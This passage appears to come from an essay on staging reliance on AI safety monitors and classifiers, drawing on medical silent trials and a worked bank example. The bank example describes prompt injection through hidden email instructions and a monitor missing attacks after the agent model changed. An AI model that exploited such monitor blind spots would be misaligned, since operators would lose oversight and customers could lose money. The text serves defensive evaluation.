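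Developers revise their overall judgements. In July 2026, Anthropic assessed the risk from misalignment as "very low" in the Opus 5 system card. In September, the Opus 5.5 card described the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low", following the August *Risk Report*. A customer relying on the July assessment could have missed the change, because the two ratings differ by one word.

### Is an imperfect suite better than none?

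Without a suite, a buyer has to rely on reputation, demonstrations and the developer's account. Even 25 scenarios can show that one model cheats in most runs and another in very few, a difference most buyers couldn't discover for themselves. A suite also makes judgements easier to correct, because critics can dispute a particular task or grader.

But a pass can do harm if it leads people to drop other precautions. Suppose 10 of 100 new models are dangerous. Without a suite, developers release all of them cautiously, with limited access and manual review, and these precautions prevent harm from three-quarters of the dangerous ones. A new suite then catches seven of the ten, and developers hold those back:

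| Policy | Dangerous models released | Expected number that cause harm |
|---|---|---|
| No suite, precautions in place | 10 | 2.5 |
| Suite, precautions kept | 3 | 0.75 |
| Suite, precautions dropped after a pass | 3 | 3 |

The suite misses 30% of dangerous models, while developers' existing precautions let through 25%. Adding the suite therefore cuts the harm by 70% if developers keep their precautions, but makes things slightly worse than having no suite if they drop them. Replacing precautions with a suite increases harm whenever the suite misses a larger share of dangerous models than the precautions would have let through. Developers rarely know a new suite's miss rate, and ten successful trials on deliberately faulty models would not be enough to rule out a rate of 25%.

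## How should reliance on a new tool be widened?

Operators can widen their reliance on a new tool by doing more in response to its alarms, or by dropping other checks because it has raised none. They usually learn whether its alarms are reliable before they learn whether its silence is, so they should seldom expand both kinds of reliance at the same time. People disagree about how much of either to allow on the first day.

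### Three positions on early reliance

The most cautious position is not to rely on a tool at all until people independent of its developer have tested it on the operator's own cases. Medicine comes closest to this, although hospitals sometimes test tools that their own staff built. In *The silent trial*, Kwong, Erdman and colleagues (2022) tested a model that used ultrasound images of infants' kidneys to predict which children would need surgery for a blockage. Its AUROC fell from 0.90 on the development data to 0.50 on new patients, no better than chance. At the chosen threshold, it classed every kidney as obstructed. Doctors couldn't see the predictions, so nobody ordered an invasive test because of them.

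Waiting does more harm when the tool works. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* cites a trial at several sites in which TREWS, a sepsis alarm from Johns Hopkins, reduced deaths. A longer silent test would have withheld that benefit. When there is no older safeguard, it is also unclear which choice is cautious. A company that won't rely on its new misuse classifier can keep the AI system closed until the classifier passes, which is safe but expensive, or open the system with no classifier, which is usually worse than using an untested one.

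Anthropic took a different position when it launched Fable 5 with a very broad biology classifier instead of holding the model back for "weeks or months". That choice is easiest to defend when a miss could be catastrophic and a false alarm does little harm, because the operator can then launch without an accurate estimate of the false-positive rate. But releasing the model also meant trusting the classifier when it flagged nothing.

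An operator can also add the tool without removing any existing checks, which is how OpenAI describes its agent monitor. *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (Wu, 2026) describes a small working example. Wu runs an AI system that writes daily digests, and people reading them had found about 70% of the failures that gave no usable error signal. Wu added a monitor for fabricated content but kept a person's weekly half-hour of reading the output. The reader now spends less of that time on familiar faults and more on looking for new ones. The tests support this division, since the monitor's fixed rules caught all six test cases based on past failures but none of four new kinds.

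Which position is best depends on the costs and on what already protects the system:

| Position | Cost of a miss | Cost of a false alarm | Older safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for independent tests | Low, or covered by the older safeguard | High | Works well |
| Rely at once, with a wide margin | Very high | Low | None, or too weak |
| Add a layer and drop nothing | High | Moderate | Works, but misses some cases |

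Most operators who already have a working safeguard can combine waiting with adding a layer. They can run the tool for a few weeks without acting on its alarms, then start acting on them. If both errors would have very serious consequences and no safeguard exists, none of the three positions is good enough, and the operator should restrict what the AI system can do.

### Five stages of reliance

The operator can then widen the tool's role in stages, with conditions for entering and leaving each one:

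| Stage | What is at stake | Evidence needed to enter | What sends the tool back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow mode | Staff time; any harm still goes ahead | Known cases give the expected results after installation | A broken data feed |
| Advice to a reviewer | Reviewers' attention | A random sample of alarms justifies the cost of reading them, and the team can read them all | A growing backlog, or reviewers who stop responding |
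| Holding cases for review | Delays for innocent users | Precision justifies the delay, and reviewers judge planted cases correctly | Waits beyond a set limit, or a fall in precision |
| Automatic action | Wrong actions that nobody stops | Automatic action does better than holding, and staff have tested how to undo it | A serious wrong action, or too many successful appeals |
| Removal of an older check | Every case that only the older check would catch | High recall on fresh tests, and a record of how little the older check catches alone | A change to the tool, the model or the users, or a miss the older check would have caught |

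The first four stages depend mostly on how reliable the tool's alarms are, while only the last depends mainly on how reliable the absence of an alarm is. The order can change when automatic action causes little disruption and is easy to reverse. For example, falling back to a weaker model, as Fable 5 did, may disturb a user less than waiting an hour for a reviewer.

Different alarms can be at different stages. *SECUREVENT* (2026), a design for monitoring the messages that pass between software systems, starts in shadow mode and then matches the response to the monitor's confidence. A weak signal triggers an alert with extra detail, a medium one may require the user to log in again, and a strong one can lead to the traffic being cut off or quarantined.

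Operators should write down the conditions for wider use before they see a tool's results, because the people who decide whether it is ready often want it to succeed. Wu did this for a monitor, which could leave shadow mode if it had no unrepaired recurring false alarm, cost almost nothing on quiet days, and had either caught a real problem or raised no alarms. It qualified after 26 days without an alarm. It also raised none in 12 recorded days of live use, so Wu reported its precision as undefined rather than 100%.

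That was enough to start acting on the monitor's alarms, since a tool that raises no alarms doesn't disrupt anyone's work. It would not have been enough to justify dropping an existing check, because there may have been nothing for the monitor to catch.

Wu also found that the program never loaded the setting for leaving shadow mode, so the monitor would have stayed in shadow mode while its operator believed it was live. After Wu fixed this, the first day's reports wrongly showed the monitor affecting quality scores. Operators should therefore run a known bad case through the system after every change of stage and check that the system handles it correctly.

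It should also be easy to reduce reliance on a tool. *Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* (2026) describes a company gateway that always records usage but has a separate switch for enforcement, which administrators can set for one pilot group at a time. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* reports that the University of Michigan paused its sepsis alerts in April 2020 after nurses reported too many of them. This was three to four weeks after the hospital admitted its first COVID-19 patient.

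### Silent trials and DECIDE-AI

Hospitals call shadow mode a silent trial. Campanella, Croken and colleagues (2026), in *STEP*, cite a review that found 75 of them in 16 countries. Such trials are good at finding faults in how a model connects to the systems around it. Kwong and colleagues first suspected that their kidney model had failed because the new patients were younger and more often had the blockage on the right side, but adjusting for these differences barely helped. The main cause was that the model had learned from JPEG files and the new images were PNG files. Saving them as JPEGs raised the AUROC from 0.50 to about 0.85, and after retraining it reached 0.91 on another set of patients. An AI monitor could fail in the same way if the live system formats transcripts differently from the vendor's tests.

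Hospitals also use silent trials to choose settings. A chest X-ray tool in Manchester can report 124 kinds of finding, and each site must decide in advance which ones will move a patient up the queue. According to *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection*, staff use the tool's output from a silent trial to estimate how each choice would affect workload and the share of important cases it catches. The buyer of an AI monitor could choose its alert categories the same way.

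The trials can be slow, and they leave gaps. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* reports that one trial at a children's hospital took six months to collect 1,052 admissions. Campanella and colleagues' software, which three institutions have used, can show whether a model receives its cases and returns results in time, but they write that it does not establish effectiveness, safety or whether the results apply elsewhere. *Boundary-stratified safety evaluation of large language models for clinical decision support* recommends adding deliberate tests of difficult cases. Operators of AI monitors need seeded tests for much the same reason.

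In a silent trial, nobody acts on the output, so the trial can't show what people will do with it. The DECIDE-AI guideline covers the next step, in which a few clinicians use the system on real patients. *Reporting guideline for the early stage clinical evaluation of decision support systems* (Vasey, Nagendran and colleagues, 2022) describes how 151 experts from 18 countries agreed on 27 items that such studies should report. The guideline emphasizes safety and how people work with the system, including how their performance changes with practice. Developers may modify the system during the study if they do so safely and report the changes.

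The experts discussed users' trust but left it out of DECIDE-AI because there was no accepted way to measure it. The guideline covers what researchers report, not how they run a study, so a badly designed study can still comply.

A recent deployment shows why operators need separate evidence before they widen reliance on a tool. *Lessons learned from deploying imaging AI with the open PACS-AI platform* (Kadoury, Hussin and colleagues, 2026) describes a system installed at six hospitals, where clinicians see a model's results only after a silent trial. If monitoring finds a serious performance gap between groups of patients, the model returns to silent testing, and the hospital rolls it back if the problem remains. At one hospital, clinicians rated only 15% of the reports, and 78% of their ratings were positive. They also looked more often at flagged and disputed cases, so the 78% is a poor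 estimate of accuracy and even weaker evidence about whether the tool was right when it flagged nothing.

The results for Epic's updated sepsis model also support local testing. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* covers 227,091 hospital stays in four American health systems. The AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, far above the 0.63 that the University of Michigan measured for the original model. But results varied widely between institutions and the alert burden was high, so the study recommends that each hospital do its own validation.

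How a hospital handles alarms can also undo a model's accuracy. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* simulated letting staff temporarily mute alerts, and the AUROC fell to 0.53. Patients who later developed sepsis often had early false alarms, so muting alerts after those probably hid the later true ones. A security team that mutes alerts on a customer's account for a day after a false alarm could miss true alarms in the same way.

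### Twelve weeks at a bank

Suppose a bank uses an AI agent to handle 20,000 customer requests a day. Two sessions a day are harmful, but the bank doesn't know the number. In most of them, hidden instructions in an email make the agent send money to the wrong account. Staff already approve every payment over $500, about 150 a day. The bank buys a monitor that reads every session. The bank's reviewers can check 80 alarms a day, and its testers write 20 new seeded cases a week.

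A harmful session costs the bank $5,000 on average. Checking an alarm costs $10, holding a harmless session costs another $30, and cancelling one by mistake costs $500. Reviewers prevent half the harm if they check alarms while sessions continue, and all of it if they hold the sessions.

Each stage has to do better than the previous one. Giving alarms to reviewers is worthwhile if precision is above 0.4% ($10 / $2,500). Holding sessions is better once precision is above 1.2%, because the harm it prevents then outweighs the delays. Automatic cancellation is better than holding only if precision is above 98%. Reviewers would already stop the harmful sessions they held, so cancelling saves only the $10 review on each true alarm and costs an extra $460 on each false one.

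The table shows the results since the last change to the monitor or the agent, with 95% intervals:

| Weeks | Use of alarms | Alarms a day | Precision | Seeded cases flagged | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | Shadow mode | 120 | 1.5% (0.9% to 2.4%) | 37 of 40 | 80% to 98% |
| 3–4 | Advice | 70 | 2.6% (1.7% to 3.7%) | 37 of 40 | 80% to 98% |
| 5–6 | Holding | 70 | 2.6% (1.9% to 3.3%) | 74 of 80 | 84% to 97% |
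| 7–8, new agent model | Holding | 55 | 2.1% (1.2% to 3.3%) | 24 of 40 | 43% to 75% |
| 9–12, revised monitor | Shadow mode for a week, then holding | 65 | 2.9% (2.1% to 3.7%) | 76 of 80 | 88% to 99% |

In shadow mode, the monitor raises 120 alarms a day, more than the team can read, so reviewers check 80 at random. About 50 of the 120 come from customers who are moving house and change several details at once, so the vendor adds an exception for them. Thieves who take over an account also change several details, so the bank runs the monitor with and without the exception on the same 40 seeded cases. Both versions flag the same 37.

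Precision is already high enough for advice, but it might be too low for holding sessions. By the end of week 4, the whole interval for precision is above 1.2%, so the bank starts holding flagged sessions. In week 6, a manager proposes raising the limit for payment approvals from $500 to $2,000, because the monitor has flagged 74 of 80 seeded cases. The bank refuses, since recall could be as low as 84%.

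In week 7, the agent's supplier replaces its model. The monitor had relied on the agent's notes about its plans, and the new model writes shorter ones. The monitor still flags the old recorded test cases, but it flags only 24 of 40 cases made with the new model. Alarms also fall from 70 a day to 55, which could be mistaken for an improvement.

The bank keeps holding flagged sessions, because about one alarm in 50 is still correct and going back to shadow mode would let those sessions through. It has to rebuild its trust in unflagged sessions from zero. It would prefer to go back to the earlier model, as the Pentagon's test manual suggests for military AI, but the supplier has withdrawn that model.

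The vendor's revised monitor, which also reads the agent's actions, runs in shadow mode beside the old one in week 9. *VeriWeave Govern* (Mohsenzadegan, Tavakkoli and Kyamakya, 2026) suggests rerunning saved cases under a new set of rules and inspecting the decisions that change. The bank does the same with live traffic. Reviewers read the old monitor's 55 alarms a day and the 20 that only the revised one raises, which together just fit their capacity. Over the week, the alarms that only the revised monitor raises include five harmful sessions, while those that only the old one raises include none. The revised monitor's precision that week is 2.9%, with an interval from 1.5% to 4.8%, so it takes over the holding in week 10.

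Trust in the alarms has therefore recovered after one week. By week 12, it still doesn't justify automatic cancellation, because only 40 of the 182 alarms in the highest-scoring tenth are true. Trust in the absence of an alarm has taken four weeks to rise slightly above its week 6 level, and the payment approvals stay in place.

### Objections to going in stages

In weeks 7 to 12, the bank spends $12,600 on running approvals alongside the monitor, at $2 each. The approvals stop six harmful payments that the monitor missed, saving $30,000. Five of those payments come in weeks 7 and 8. In weeks 9 to 12, the approvals cost $8,400 and save only $5,000, so the bank should drop them if it judges by those weeks alone. An older check saves the most money when the new tool fails, so operators should judge it over a period that includes at least one model update. If the monitor does well through several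 updates, the bank can raise the limit a little at a time.

Staff may also rely on the monitor more than the rules allow, since neither practice nor instructions reliably prevent complacency. Sometimes staff ignore a tool instead. At one large health system, they acknowledged only 13% of sepsis alerts in 2023, according to *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*. The bank can hide the monitor's verdict from the people who approve payments until they have decided. It can also plant harmful payments that the monitor doesn't flag and count how many the approvers stop. If that share falls from 80% to 50%, the bank has unintentionally lost much of the older check.

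Models often change before there is complete evidence about what it means when the tool raises no alarm. *Agentic AI workflows in anatomic pathology* suggests that hospitals consider revalidating after changes to prompts or permissions as well, which are even more frequent. Some tools may therefore never reach the last stage, so operators should budget for keeping the older check.

Shadow runs can catch some problems before an update goes live. In experiments with embodied agents, *Governed Capability Evolution* (2026) found that shadow runs caught 40% of the faults detected in upgrades, after isolated tests had caught the other 60%. The bank could have tried the new model in a shadow run in week 7 if its supplier had given it notice. Nobody has established how often to repeat such checks. Rao and colleagues list the best timing among the open questions in AI monitoring, so twelve weeks is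 only an example.

Operators with no older safeguard to keep can create a temporary one by limiting the AI system. A new company could cap its agent's payments at $100, delay them by a day, or let the agent draft payments that a person sends. It can raise the cap as it gathers evidence that the payments the monitor doesn't flag are safe. These limits make the product less useful, but they work even against attacks that the monitor doesn't recognise.

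### What small operators should ask a vendor

A clinic or a small lender may have nobody who can write realistic attacks, so it depends on the vendor's evidence. In medical AI, this evidence often seems thin. *A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device* examined 36 commercial products that analyse eye images. Seven had no published peer-reviewed evidence. Of the studies on the others, only 38% were independent of the manufacturer, and few stated which model version they had tested. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) cites a finding that only 9% of AI healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had a plan for checking performance after release.

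A small operator should ask for:

| Request | A useful answer |
|---|---|
| Recall at the threshold we will use, by type of case | "285 of 300 hidden-instruction attacks, and 9 of 15 in long sessions" |
| False-positive rate for customers like ours | "0.2% at four lenders, measured on live traffic" |
| Who tested it, and which version | A named outside tester and the version on sale |
| Known gaps and past failures | "It does not read attachments" |
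| Notice of changes | "Two weeks, and you can delay the update" |
| A way to run it without blocking | A separate switch that the customer controls |
| Checks after the sale | New tests every month, with results sent to customers |

Operators should also ask for a few cases with known answers. Kadoury and colleagues ship ten benchmark exams with each of their models, because different versions of the same software library had processed images differently. If the results match the known answers, the installation probably works. Ten cases are too few to estimate recall well, but a clinic can run them in a few minutes after every update.

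If the vendor can't say how many harmful cases it has tested the tool on, the operator should treat recall as unknown. The operator can still use the tool as an extra layer, starting with a few weeks in shadow mode. *The Integrator Advantage* (2026), which offers small and medium-sized companies a 90-day plan for adopting AI agents, calls shadow mode the most important discipline. Staff who know what normal business looks like can review the alarms from those weeks without help from specialist testers.

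Small operators can also pool their tests. Ten lenders that each write six independent seeded cases would have 60 between them, enough to support a claim of 95% recall if the tool misses none. They would all have to use the same version of the tool with the same settings, and have similar customers.
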